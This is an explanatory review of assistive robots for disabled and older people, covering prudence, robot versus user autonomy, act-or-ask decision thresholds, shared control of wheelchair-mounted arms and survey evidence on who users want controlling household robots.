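# Prudence in assistive robots that do many tasks: when to act and when to defer to people

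## What assistive robots decide, and what prudence means for them

An assistive robot helps a disabled, ill or older person with daily activities by doing physical work, giving reminders and advice, or both. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people live with a significant disability, which can make it hard to eat, dress, wash or get about alone. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviews 87 papers on robots that help through physical contact or by moving things. Most of that research is about helping people find their way, feeding them, and picking up objects. The review distinguishes these robots from socially assistive robots, which help through talk and company, for instance by coaching someone through exercises.

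Many assistive robots do one job. PARO, a robotic baby seal that costs about £6,000, only soothes people with dementia. Ingenia's *The future of assistive robots* points out that a person with several needs might have to buy several such devices, where one general-purpose machine could serve. A multi-task robot is a general-purpose machine that does several kinds of task with different stakes and must choose among them. In an early example from 2013, Chen and colleagues used one PR2, a wheeled research robot with arms, to help people with severe motor impairments scratch an itch, shave, fetch objects and socialise. According to *A Model Predictive Approach for Online Mobile Manipulation of Nonholonomic Objects* (2019), a person directly controlled the robot in all of these tasks, so it had little to decide. A robot that chooses for itself also needs a way to know when to defer, which means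 leaving a decision to a person by asking, waiting, obeying or handing over control.

### One machine through one day

Ruth, an invented user, is 79 and lives alone, with a daughter nearby. A stroke has weakened her left side. Her robot is also invented, but it combines existing kinds of machine.

At eight the robot reminds Ruth to take a blood-pressure tablet, which is the work of a reminder robot. Ruth answers that she has already taken it, but the sensor on the pillbox did not detect it being opened. The robot can repeat the reminder, let the matter drop, or tell her daughter.

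At breakfast, the robot does the job of a wheelchair-mounted arm, a robot arm attached to the side of a powered wheelchair. Users steer these arms to lift a cup or open a door. Here the arm brings a spoon to Ruth's mouth, and it has to wait while she is chewing or speaking. Later in the morning she asks for her glasses. The robot, now acting as a mobile robot with an arm, drives to the bedroom and finds two pairs on the table. After lunch it connects to her wheelchair and acts as the software of a smart wheelchair, which uses sensors to brake or steer round obstacles. When Ruth heads for a doorway at a poor angle, the software has to decide whether to correct her or let her scrape the frame and learn the turn.

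In the evening, the robot tidies. A newspaper on the floor may be rubbish, or it may be the one with the half-finished crossword. The robot's battery is low, and it is supposed to listen for falls from ten o'clock. At two in the morning, there is a thud in the bathroom.

The robot could probably carry out any of these actions once someone had decided which was right. The difficulty is repeatedly choosing whether to act, ask, wait or call someone, with only partial information about what Ruth wants.

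### Meanings of prudence

People would call a machine that chose well on such a day prudent, but the word has at least three meanings, and a choice can be prudent in one sense but not in another.

The oldest is Aristotle's practical wisdom, in Greek *phronesis*, which translators sometimes render as "prudence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* describes it as an ability, acquired through upbringing and habit, to see on each occasion which course of action reasons best support. A teaching text, *Extract 5*, divides it into four abilities: having a general conception of what is good or bad for people, perceiving what a particular situation requires in light of that conception, deliberating well, and acting on the result. The second matters a great deal in Ruth's kitchen. When she says "I've taken it" this morning, a general belief that medicine is good for her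 is not enough to tell whether she is mistaken, she is telling a small lie, or the pillbox is faulty. Aristotle, in *Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics*, holds that practical wisdom concerns what can vary, which is one reason to doubt that a fixed list of instructions could replace it. Whether a machine can have practical wisdom at all is a separate dispute.

In everyday English, prudence more often means holding back or checking when unsure. Engineers can express this caution mathematically, but it is only part of good judgement, and a robot can have too much of it. A robot that asked Ruth forty questions a day would be nearly useless, and one that waited for an unconscious woman's permission to call an ambulance would endanger her.

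Philosophers also use "prudential" for what concerns a person's own good, as opposed to duties towards others. Somebody who saves for old age is prudent in this sense. An assistive robot's prudence concerns the user's good rather than its own, which can lead to paternalism, meaning acting for someone's good without their consent or against their will. When Ruth skips her tablet because it makes her dizzy, concern for her health is a reason for the robot to press her to take it, but pressing hard enough becomes paternalistic.

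Aristotle's idea of prudence is the broadest of the three and the most useful for judging a robot. On this reading, prudence is good judgement about what to do in a particular situation, including when to seek advice or hold back. It includes caution, care for the person's good, and the ability to recognise when either has gone too far.

### Robot autonomy and user autonomy

Robot autonomy is how far a robot chooses and carries out actions without a person directing it at that moment. User autonomy is the person's ability and right to run their own life. Robot research has focused far more on the machine's autonomy than on the person's. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that used "autonomy" or a related word. Of these, 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied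 a definition, which in 178 cases was the absence of a human operator. Eleven papers used the word only for human autonomy.

The literature on human autonomy is much richer outside robotics. Kim and colleagues group it under two main headings, self-determination (a sense of internal control over one's actions, choices and identity) and independence (freedom from outside control). *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes a related distinction between self-sufficiency (doing a task without help) and self-directedness (choosing one's own goals), and treats dependence as relative to a task. Those ideas were framed for artificial agents, but they fit Ruth fairly well. She depends on the machine to lift the spoon, but not to decide what to eat or when she has had enough.

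More robot autonomy need not mean less user autonomy. If the robot can find Ruth's glasses by itself, she can read her letters at eleven instead of waiting for her daughter at six, so both kinds of autonomy increase. If it hides the biscuits on its own initiative, its autonomy increases but hers decreases. A robot with very little autonomy, which makes her steer every joint of its arm with a weak hand, may leave her in full control but unable to drink from a cup. Nanavati and colleagues' review cites a study of robot-assisted feeding in which users with more severe mobility impairments preferred more robot autonomy than users with milder ones. The review also found that users often want to set the robot's goal themselves, and that they want to be able to stop it at any time. Users can keep both of these powers and still leave much of the work in between to the robot.

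Kim and colleagues make a similar point about operating a robot. On older scales, human and robot involvement add up to a fixed total, so 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. Their taxonomy scores the two separately, so both can be high, as with a swarm of drones under an attentive operator, or low, as with a robot that wanders with no goal and no operator.

How much control a person has can also differ from their sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. When software unobtrusively corrects a joystick's signals, the user may still feel in control even though the machine does much of the steering. Conversely, Ruth may have freely chosen to have the robot tidy every afternoon and still feel that things in her house move about without her.

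### How researchers classify levels of robot autonomy

The best-known scales divide autonomy into levels. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten, from a machine that does what the operator requires, through one that offers options, to one that makes all the decisions. In 2014 Beer and colleagues published a ten-level scale for robots that work with people, running from remote control to full autonomy. Their framework also includes three questions for designers, which have probably been more useful than the numbered levels: what the task is and what happens if it fails; which parts of the sensing, planning and acting the robot should do; and how well it can do them.

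Nanavati and colleagues use these questions to compare real systems. A guide robot for blind people has to do the sensing, but designs differ in what they leave to the user. Some let the user choose which way to turn at a junction, while others suggest a direction and leave all the pushing and steering to the user. In one system for people with motor impairments, the user and robot both survey the scene, and the robot suggests a few possible grasps and then picks up the object by itself. The review found no level of autonomy that was best in every case.

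*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a recent system of kitchen robots whose level of autonomy can be adjusted. The robots take commands from an eye tracker and from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest setting, the user steers the robot with their gaze, selects each object and commands each action. At the middle setting, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there on its own. At the highest setting, the user only selects an item, such as a drink, and the robot does everything else.

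For older people, a more telling distinction is between two arrangements in the middle of the ladder, which *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* compares. In one, the robot suggests an activity and waits for explicit agreement. This keeps the user aware and in control but requires more communication. In the other, the robot announces what it is doing and continues unless the user objects, which is less work for the user but may seem like the robot is taking over. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the person. Ruth has spoken slowly since her stroke, so a five-second chance to object is less useful to her than to her daughter.

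Any single scale of autonomy also combines things that vary separately. Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms of robot autonomy. The examples in the right-hand column are from Ruth's fictional day.

| Form | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the robot runs without a human operator | Vacuuming the bedroom with nobody at the controls |
| Intentional | How far the robot works towards a goal that it represents | Heading for the bedroom to get the glasses, not just roaming |
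| Shared | How far person and robot both take a purposeful part | Ruth pushes the joystick while the software trims the path |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour nobody fixed beforehand | Finding a way round a chair that the daughter moved |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons and decides, moral choices included | Weighing whether a missed tablet warrants a call |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves, and how long its energy lasts | Working in every room on one charge |

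Even these six forms do not cover authority. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on hospital robots, recommends reporting what a robot can do separately from who sets its goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override it and who remains accountable. A home robot can be excellent at moving around even if it should not make any decisions on its own.

### What several tasks add

A feeding robot can have one policy about when to ask, which its designers tune to one kind of mistake. A single policy doesn't work for a robot that does many tasks, because the stakes change from hour to hour. A mistake with the spoon can choke or cut someone, but a mistake with the newspaper only means that Ruth misses her crossword.

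Some tasks that look alike call for different amounts of deference. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) reports a study in which people played household robots and chose how independently to work. For undemanding tasks they mostly chose full autonomy. Putting away toys and throwing out rubbish took about the same physical ability, yet some players gave up full autonomy over the rubbish because they sometimes needed a human to confirm that a thing was rubbish. Since people played the robots, the result concerns human judgement about the tasks, not machine performance. It still suggests that a task's physical difficulty is a poor guide to how much a robot should ask.

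The stakes also vary within one task. When a robot tidies a home, misplacing a carton of milk matters more than misplacing a notebook because the milk spoils. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) simulates a household in which a language model plays the resident and may undo, allow or redirect what a robot did unasked. The model's instructions discourage undoing harmless moves and give perishable food outside the fridge as a case where undoing makes sense.

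Tasks also compete. While the arm is feeding Ruth, it cannot fetch the telephone, and a robot that carries laundry all evening may be charging in another room when she falls. A robot that judged each task in isolation would misjudge its value, because that value also depends on what else is waiting and what may come up later.

Permission for one task does not extend to another. Ingenia gives the hypothetical example of people who do not mind a robot dispensing medication but would prefer a human carer to help them eat. Permission may differ even between closely related actions. Ruth may let the robot bring the pillbox but not report missed doses, and she may accept a microphone that listens for falls but object to one that follows her telephone calls. Preferences can also depend on place. Nanavati and colleagues describe work on a navigation aid whose users wanted the robot to have less autonomy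 in less controlled surroundings, such as outdoors.

Finally, several people may give the robot instructions. Ruth asks for a biscuit, but her daughter has told the robot to keep sugar away from her, and a visiting nurse has entered a third set of instructions. A remote operator may also drive the robot over a network when it gets stuck. Nanavati and colleagues recommend offering several levels of autonomy on one robot, partly so that the person receiving care and the caregiver can have different interfaces. This helps with access, but it doesn't determine whose instruction the robot should follow when instructions conflict.

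Although there are many papers on this subject, the evidence is limited. Most of the papers in that review studied only one level of autonomy, and half included no participants with disabilities.

### When to act and when to ask

The standard way to decide whether to act or ask comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

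A simple version for a robot needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the robot's best guess about what to do is right. Acting rightly brings a benefit *B*, acting wrongly does harm *H*, and asking costs *q* in time and annoyance. Suppose also that the person's answer is reliable and always leads to the right action. Then:

- Acting at once is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.
- Asking first is worth *B* − *q*, whatever the value of *p*.

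Acting is better when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* > *B* − *q*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *q*/(*B* + *H*).

A wrong action loses the benefit *B* and does the harm *H*, for a total loss of *B* + *H*. The probability that the action is wrong is 1 − *p*, so the expected loss from acting without asking is (1 − *p*)(*B* + *H*). Asking removes that risk but imposes a burden of *q*, so the robot should ask whenever the expected loss is larger than *q*.

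An example with invented numbers shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose two tasks both have *B* = 10 and *q* = 2. Handing over medication has *H* = 50, because the wrong tablet can do serious harm, and tidying has *H* = 2.

| Task | *B* + *H* | Act without asking only if *p* exceeds | Value of acting at *p* = 90% | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 60 | 96.7% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
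| Tidying | 12 | 83.3% | 8.8 | 8.0 |

A robot that is 90% sure in both cases should therefore ask about the tablet and go ahead with the tidying. A single confidence threshold for all its tasks would be wrong for some of them.

The assumption about answers suits a question like "which of these two bottles?", where any reply sends the robot to the right one. Horvitz mainly considered questions about whether the user wants a service at all, where a "no" means that nothing happens. If doing nothing is worth zero, asking is then worth only *pB* − *q*, and the threshold for acting without asking becomes 1 − *q*/*H*. For medication, the threshold barely changes, to 96%. The robot can now also choose to do nothing, and with these numbers it should do so below 20%, ask between 20% and 96%, and act above that. For tidying, the robot should never ask, because asking is as bad as making the mistake.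 It should tidy whenever *p* is above about 17%.

That last result will seem wrong to many people, probably because the value of *H* is too low. Two points may be fair for the effort of putting a newspaper back, but the harm is greater if having her things moved makes Ruth feel that she no longer runs her own house. If *H* is 20, the threshold in the original formula rises from 83.3% to 93.3%. Someone has to choose these values, and Horvitz let LookOut's users do it, either by stating how good or bad each outcome was or by setting the two thresholds directly. In a home, this would be a simple way to respect the user's autonomy, provided that the person can use the controls and change the settings later.

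The values also change with circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. The burden of asking, *q*, also varies. If it rises to 5 because Ruth is asleep, the medication threshold in the original formula drops to 91.7%, so the robot needs less confidence to act on her medication because she is hard to consult. Letting the robot wait solves this problem. LookOut delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading the message. In a university lecture, Mutlu recasts the analysis as a choice to act, ask or wait. The designer checks whether acting is worthwhile, whether the system has enough information, whether the moment is right and whether the user can stay in control. If any answer is no, the system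 asks or waits.

The rule depends on accurate inputs. A robot that is overconfident about *p* will act when it should ask, and people sometimes give wrong answers, which makes asking less useful than the formula assumes. The rule also leaves out permission. The robot might be 99% sure that calling the daughter about the missed tablet would do Ruth good, but it would still need Ruth's agreement to make such calls.

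## A robot arm whose user sets how much the machine steers

When a user steers a robot arm with a joystick, the choice between acting and deferring comes up continually, rather than once as it does with a missed tablet. Software can leave each command alone, correct it slightly or replace it before it reaches the motors. A few research teams have let users decide how much the software intervenes.

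### Why an arm is hard to steer

A robot's hand can move in three directions (sideways, back and forth, up and down) and turn in three ways, and its gripper can open and close, but a standard wheelchair joystick has only two axes. Designers usually divide the movements into modes and give the user a button to switch between them. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) used an arm with four modes, and pushing the joystick left does something different in each. One mode moves the hand across the table, one controls height and wrist rotation, one angles the wrist, and one controls the fingers.

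Switching between control modes is slow. Earlier research cited in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that it took up 17.4% of task time. An expert user of one commercial arm told interviewers that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Some movements, such as opening a cabinet door, are also difficult to make with only two axes at a time. The door swings in an arc, so the robot's hand has to move and turn together, and the user must keep alternating between modes. When participants in the 2025 study tried this with a joystick, several ignored the wrist mode and pulled in straight lines, and the door often bounced back. Only 39% of the joystick attempts succeeded within five minutes.

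Steering the arm with the head instead of a joystick doesn't remove the need to switch between groups of movements. *AMiCUS 2.0* (Rudigkeit and Gebhard, 2020) describes a head-controlled interface for people paralysed in all four limbs. Nodding, tilting and turning the head give only three signals, so the user has to switch between four groups. In the first version, users switched with a quick nod, which many found difficult and which made their necks ache. The second version replaced the nod with an on-screen slider that needs only slow, smooth movements.

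### Blending two commands

Software can make steering easier by pushing the arm towards whatever the user seems to be reaching for. In shared control, it combines the user's command and its own into one movement. (Many of the papers discussed here call this "shared autonomy".) The standard formula is

output = *α* × robot's command + (1 − *α*) × user's command.

Each command has a direction and a speed. The number *α* ranges from 0, where the user does all the steering, to 1, where the robot does.

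Suppose that a user pushes the arm straight ahead while the software, which has worked out a path to a cup, steers to the right at the same speed. At *α* = 0.5 the output is equal parts ahead and right, so the arm moves diagonally, 45° away from what the user asked for. At *α* = 0.75 it is three parts right to one part ahead, and the departure is about 72°. For perpendicular commands of equal size, the tangent of this angle is *α*/(1 − *α*). The angles are much smaller when the two commands nearly agree:

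| *α* | Departure from the user's command, if the robot's is 90° away | The same, if the robot's is 30° away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° | 7° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 15° |
| 0.75 | 72° | 23° |
| 1 | 90° | 30° |

So *α* alone is a poor measure of how much control a user has given up. At a setting of 0.75, the user may barely notice the software's steering if it has picked the right cup, but will find it very hard to steer the arm away from the wrong one.

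In many systems the software sets *α* itself, and raises it as *p*, its confidence about the user's goal, rises. This is a gradual version of the act-or-ask threshold. It works badly when the goal is not on the robot's list. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a user who steers towards a fridge that isn't on the list. A conventional system treats this as a mistake and pulls the arm towards one of its listed goals, however often the user tries again. The paper's own program stores what the user did on earlier occasions and imitates it when the current movements resemble it. A separate component estimates whether the present task resembles any past one, and if it doesn't, *α* falls and the user gets control back. This is a sensible way to defer, but it still depends only on the robot's confidence, so a user who would like to open the fridge unaided has no say in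 how much the robot steers.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robot arm shared control with them until it suited them. All 17 settled on an arrangement. According to the later paper by Collier and colleagues, they did not choose the arrangement that performed best by the usual measures, even after trying it.

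### Giving the user a dial

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, put *α* on a dial that the user could turn at any moment, and measured how different settings affected users' sense of agency. They recruited 24 people through their university, most of them under 31. Participants steered an arm with a joystick that also twisted, so they could control all three directions without changing modes, and the task required no turning of the wrist. The software knew which object was the target and controlled only direction, always steering in a straight line towards it. The joystick set the speed, and the arm stopped when the user let go. Even at *α* = 1, participants therefore controlled when the arm moved and stopped, unlike the driver of a smart wheelchair that brakes against the driver's wishes.

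In the first part of the experiment, participants had no dial, and the researchers chose the settings without disclosing them. Each participant made five pairs of attempts to grasp a small can of tomato paste and said which attempt in each pair had involved more assistance. People could generally detect a difference of 0.2 between settings but not one of 0.1. After each pair, they also rated four statements about the second attempt on a five-point scale, including that the arm moved as if obeying their will and that they felt they were causing the movement they saw.

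Agency scores on all four statements fell as *α* rose. (The researchers reversed the scale for one statement, that the arm did not move as the person intended.) The fall was clear in the middle of the range, but the differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not statistically significant. This may be partly because, with perpendicular commands, each of the two middle steps turns the arm by a further 27°, while each of the outer steps turns it by only 18°.

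Longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (*r* = 0.52). The researchers varied *α*, and more assistance both shortened the path and weakened the sense of agency, so the correlation is no reason to think that a longer route makes people feel in control. The reported significance is probably too strong as well, because each person supplied five of the 120 data points and the test treats them all as independent. The trade-off between a short path and a sense of agency held only on average. In some attempts at high settings, the path was nearly ideal and the participant's agency score stayed above the neutral point, which is the more useful result for a designer.

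The researchers also looked for a signal that a robot could measure during a task, when users can't fill in a questionnaire. They propose the disagreement angle, the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement (the departure in the table above). They base it on the comparator model, a cognitive science theory in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they get, and feel less in control when the two differ noticeably. Large average angles tended to go with agency scores below neutral. A robot could in principle track the angle and reduce *α* when the angle stays large for too long.

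Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of agency from the considered judgement that one was in control. Collier and colleagues suggest that their angle measures the feeling, but they compared it with a questionnaire that measures the judgement. The study did not include the usual test for the feeling, which asks people to estimate the delay between their action and its effect. People tend to underestimate this delay when they caused the effect themselves.

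In the second part, participants chose the setting themselves. Each made four attempts to grasp a thin water bottle and four to lift a golf ball off a tee, which needs more precise alignment. Across all 192 attempts, the average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6%, around 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in 4.7%.

The results are weak evidence that people like an even split, because the dial started at 0.5 every time. The researchers chose that value to avoid pushing anyone towards either end, but they acknowledge that they may have pushed people towards the middle. In two thirds of the attempts, the participant did not move the dial once the attempt had begun, though they could set it beforehand. Only 15.6% of attempts included a change large enough to notice. Collier and colleagues suspect that adjusting the dial while steering was too much to think about, which would be a bigger obstacle for someone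 like Ruth, who has one strong hand.

When participants moved away from the middle of the range, attempts near full assistance outnumbered attempts with none by about four to one, although the researchers had told them that speed did not matter. This also doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that people want control. The researchers say that their findings cannot be applied directly to disabled users, whose experience of agency may differ. Studies with people who might own such an arm provide better evidence about those users.

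### What likely users preferred

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010) reports the best-known early study, which Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (not the team that wrote the taxonomy of robot autonomy) ran in Florida. Ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck used an arm once a week for three weeks to fetch six household objects from two shelves. The researchers randomly assigned them either to steer every movement of the hand or to click on an object in a camera picture and let the arm fetch it.

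The automatic arm needed far fewer commands, but its users rated it slightly lower on a scale of how a device affects a person's life. On this scale, which runs from −3 to +3, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. The gap is small, and the researchers report no test of whether it could be due to chance. The automatic group also scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. Each person used only one mode, so nobody could compare the two. The study is decent evidence that saving effort did not make people happier with the arm, but only weak evidence that steering it themselves made them happier.

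Two other findings from the same experiment have held up better. In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied, while in the manual group satisfaction hardly depended on performance. Kim and colleagues infer that users tolerate their own failures better than the machine's, which is plausible, but a study with so few people can only suggest it. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) also reports that with practice the two groups ended up taking about the same time, although the automatic group still put in much less effort. According to the *Clinical Activities* page of UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab, the manual users had caught up on the shelf at counter height but remained slower on the one near the floor, where the gripper blocked their view.

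*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a feeding robot with ten people who had mobility impairments. Users chose a piece of fruit instead of steering the arm with a joystick. Three decisions remained: how to spear the fruit, when to bring it to the mouth, and at what angle to offer it. The low-autonomy version asked the user about all three. Each partly autonomous version made one of them itself, for example by approaching when its camera detected an open mouth. Participants showed no preference for the partly autonomous versions over the one that asked about everything. The researchers had shown them the mistakes automation could introduce, so they were weighing saved effort against the risk of, for example, a fork arriving at the wrong time. Eight more people watched videos online, and their ratings showed no statistically significant differences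 either.

The same study shows that the burden of answering the robot's questions depends on whether the user is eating alone or with others. People eating alone preferred to speak to the robot, but they rated a touchscreen or button higher when they ate with someone else than when they ate alone, presumably because voice commands interrupt conversation.

The newer wheelchair-arm studies are more informative because each participant tried both kinds of control. In 2024, Styler and colleagues reported on ten people they had met at a sports event for veterans who use wheelchairs. The task was to make popcorn, up to putting the lid on the jug. In one version, the user steered the arm roughly into place and tapped a circle on a touchscreen, and the software then did the fine work. Control alternated between the user and the software rather than being blended, and the user decided when the software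 took over. In the other version, the user controlled the arm only with a joystick.

| | With software help | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole task | 328 seconds | 940 seconds |
| Average number of mode switches | 17 | 165 |

Seven of the ten still preferred the joystick. The other three chose a third version, in which they steered and could ask for help at any point from a researcher who played the part of the software. Nobody preferred the fastest version. People said that steering made them feel independent and gave them a sense of accomplishment. One explained that although it was not their own hand doing the work, "my hand is on the joystick".

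The researchers point out that these were not typical users. The event attracts competitive people, and most of the ten could already drink from a cup without help. One said a friend with a higher-level injury might benefit more from the automation. Several also liked the idea of having it available for days when they felt ill or got stuck.

Preferences were more evenly split in the 2025 study. Twelve wheelchair users did a longer popcorn task and also fetched a drink, and the software again took over the fine movements when they tapped the screen. This cut the median workload rating from 40 to 23 out of 100 for the drinking task, and from 50 to 25 for the popcorn task. Six people preferred having the software's help, five preferred the joystick, and one liked both. Some who preferred the joystick were trying to beat the software's time. Others found the automated routine too rigid, or trusted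 themselves more when the software could not find a path.

In both studies, every participant used the software before doing the task by hand with the joystick. This practice may have improved their joystick results, but the joystick still wasn't faster. The researchers adopted this order in the second study after an early version, with a single six-hour session, exhausted the first five participants.

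### When more automation is better

Time and fatigue are strong reasons for automation, and laboratory studies probably understate them, because a visitor who makes popcorn once may enjoy the challenge more than an owner who needs a drink six times a day. One participant in the 2025 study expected the novelty of steering to wear off, and imagined using the automatic mode to get a drink for a visiting friend. One person in the 2024 study was too exhausted to finish the joystick version. Automation also saves time on movements that are hard to steer. *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control* reports that partial automation was significantly faster for turning knobs, picking up balls and grasping bottles, which all need fine movements. In *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, people with ALS, a disease that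 progressively paralyses the muscles, valued precise control but found it strenuous to hold their heads still and make the many tiny movements that steered the arm.

The case for letting the machine steer is even stronger when the user's commands are unreliable. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports a test of three settings with 30 healthy adults, who worked in pairs to serve themselves food and drink in a simulated kitchen. Each pair tried every setting once. Only 2 of the 15 pairs succeeded within ten minutes with the most manual setting, compared with 12 with the middle setting and 10 with full automation. Successful attempts took about two and a half minutes with full automation and seven with the middle setting. Participants generally preferred full automation.

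In tests, the software that read their brain signals could tell two imagined movements apart only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The manual setting made people rely on it repeatedly, so they had a lot of formal control but little ability to get the meal they wanted. Full automation required fewer readings, but one wrong reading could bring the wrong meal. The middle setting let people pick an object with their eyes first, which limited the effect of wrong readings. The authors warn that their ranking of the settings depends on this design, and that full automation might have done better with the eye tracker. People's sense of agency differed only slightly between settings. The largest difference favoured the middle setting over full automation and fell just short of statistical significance.

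Assistance can even strengthen the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which it did so or at least reduced the loss of agency, including one in which people credited themselves with an improvement they knew came from the machine. They caution that such research covers many kinds of automation outside robotics, so the results may not apply to a robot arm.

The comparator model suggests how both results could be true. If people compare the arm's movement with their push on the joystick, any correction will feel like interference, but if they compare the outcome with their goal, a correction that gets the cup into the gripper will feel like success. Beginners often can't translate their intentions into commands. Some participants in Florida confused two rotations of the wrist, so an arm that obeyed them perfectly went where they did not want it to go. The disagreement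 angle would have been zero at that moment, so a robot guided only by that angle would not have detected the mistake.

User control also has a practical benefit, because people can rescue a task when the robot fails. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, designed a feeding robot around this idea with two people who have quadriplegia. One of them had long let only his mother feed him, and said of a robot, "it would be me feeding me". He and the team listed things that can go wrong during a meal, such as the user coughing or getting drawn into a conversation, the fork missing, or the food falling off. Programmers could not foresee every problem, but a user who can pause the robot, send it back, repeat a movement or steer by hand can deal with most of them. The team therefore let users control the sequence of steps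 from their own phone or tablet, while the robot carries out each step automatically. Six people ate meals with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and the second of the two people who helped design it used it at home for ten meals over five days.

This evidence favours giving an arm like Ruth's a good deal of automation that she starts and stops herself. How much she wants will depend on how tired and how practised she is, and whether she cares about doing the task herself or only about getting it done. It may also vary with the chore and its risks. The robot's confidence about which cup she is reaching for doesn't reflect any of this, so software that sets *α* from confidence alone will sometimes help her expertly when she would rather have done the task herself. A dial would let her choose how much help she gets, but most people in the experiment didn't adjust theirs during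 a task, so whoever sets the starting position will often determine how much the robot helps her.

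## Household chores of differing risk, and who should hold the controls

Only the user and the software control a wheelchair-mounted arm. Other people may also control a robot that does household chores. Its manufacturer decides which actions it takes on its own, and a remote employee may take over when it gets stuck. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people how much in control they would feel under different arrangements, and which arrangement they would want for chores ranging from fetching the mail to making a snack for a child with allergies.

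### Four ways to run one robot

The 21 participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a commercial robot with one arm on a wheeled base, working in real homes. They then read about four versions of it:

- The fully autonomous version takes commands and also does some chores unasked when it detects a need.
- The user-programmed version learns chores from the user's demonstrations and then does them alone. The user can take over with a controller.
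- A professional drives the remote-operator version. The user schedules the tasks, but the operator can log in whenever the robot is on.
- The user drives the last version, from any location.

For each version, participants rated six statements about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was their agency score. The researchers then estimated how this score changed when the robot acts autonomously and when a third party programs or operates it. The user-driven robot has neither feature, and its score of 3.365 is the baseline. Autonomy lowers the score by 0.865 and a third party lowers it by 1.996. When a robot has both features, the total drop is 0.980 smaller than the sum of these two effects.

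| Version | Calculation | Agency score |
|---|---|---|
| User-driven | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| User-programmed | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| Remote operator | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

The gap between the bottom two scores is not statistically significant. Involving a third party alone lowered the rating more than twice as much as automation alone did. Once a third party was involved, automation made almost no further difference (−0.865 + 0.980 is about 0.1). The rating scale probably explains part of that, because adding the two losses would give the fully autonomous robot a score of 0.5, below the minimum possible rating of 1.

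Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a user who programs the robot decides what it does, in place of the manufacturer. A taught robot carries out the user's decisions even when nobody is steering it, whereas an operator makes their own judgements, which the user can't predict. One participant preferred the taught robot for a task with a relative because it "learns from me directly".

The explanation is plausible, but the four descriptions differed in other ways. The user-programmed robot also had an override, which may have raised its score as much as the programming did. The description of the fully autonomous robot never mentioned a manufacturer but said the robot sometimes acted unasked, so participants may have objected to that. The operator could log in at any time, which is unusually intrusive. The survey is therefore better evidence about these four combinations of features than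 about any single feature.

### How risk changed the rankings

Participants next ranked the four versions for eight household scenarios. The researchers dropped two that had confused people, which left three pairs.

The first pair of chores was watering plants and fetching the mail while the user was away. Most people wanted the fully autonomous or the user-programmed robot, including over 90% of those who stressed that little could go wrong. They most often ranked the two versions with a human driver last. More than a third raised worries about security or trust, such as a stranger reading the address on a parcel.

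The second pair of tasks was feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother while the user was out of town. The user-driven robot was the most common first choice, and only 43% ranked the user-programmed robot above the remote operator. Many wanted a person involved, even a stranger, and one participant compared the operator to a pet sitter.

For the last pair of chores, making a snack for the allergic child and fetching the user's own medication after surgery, participants overwhelmingly ranked the user-driven robot first and the fully autonomous one last, and one wrote, "I only trust myself here."

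People gave up control over the mail, where a mistake does little harm, and kept it over the medication, which fits the act-or-ask threshold. Their ranking of the robots changed with the chore, so a sense of agency wasn't all that mattered to them. The middle pair of chores shows that risk doesn't fully explain their preferences either, because a board game is mostly about company, and a robot can play it perfectly and still leave the mother lonely.

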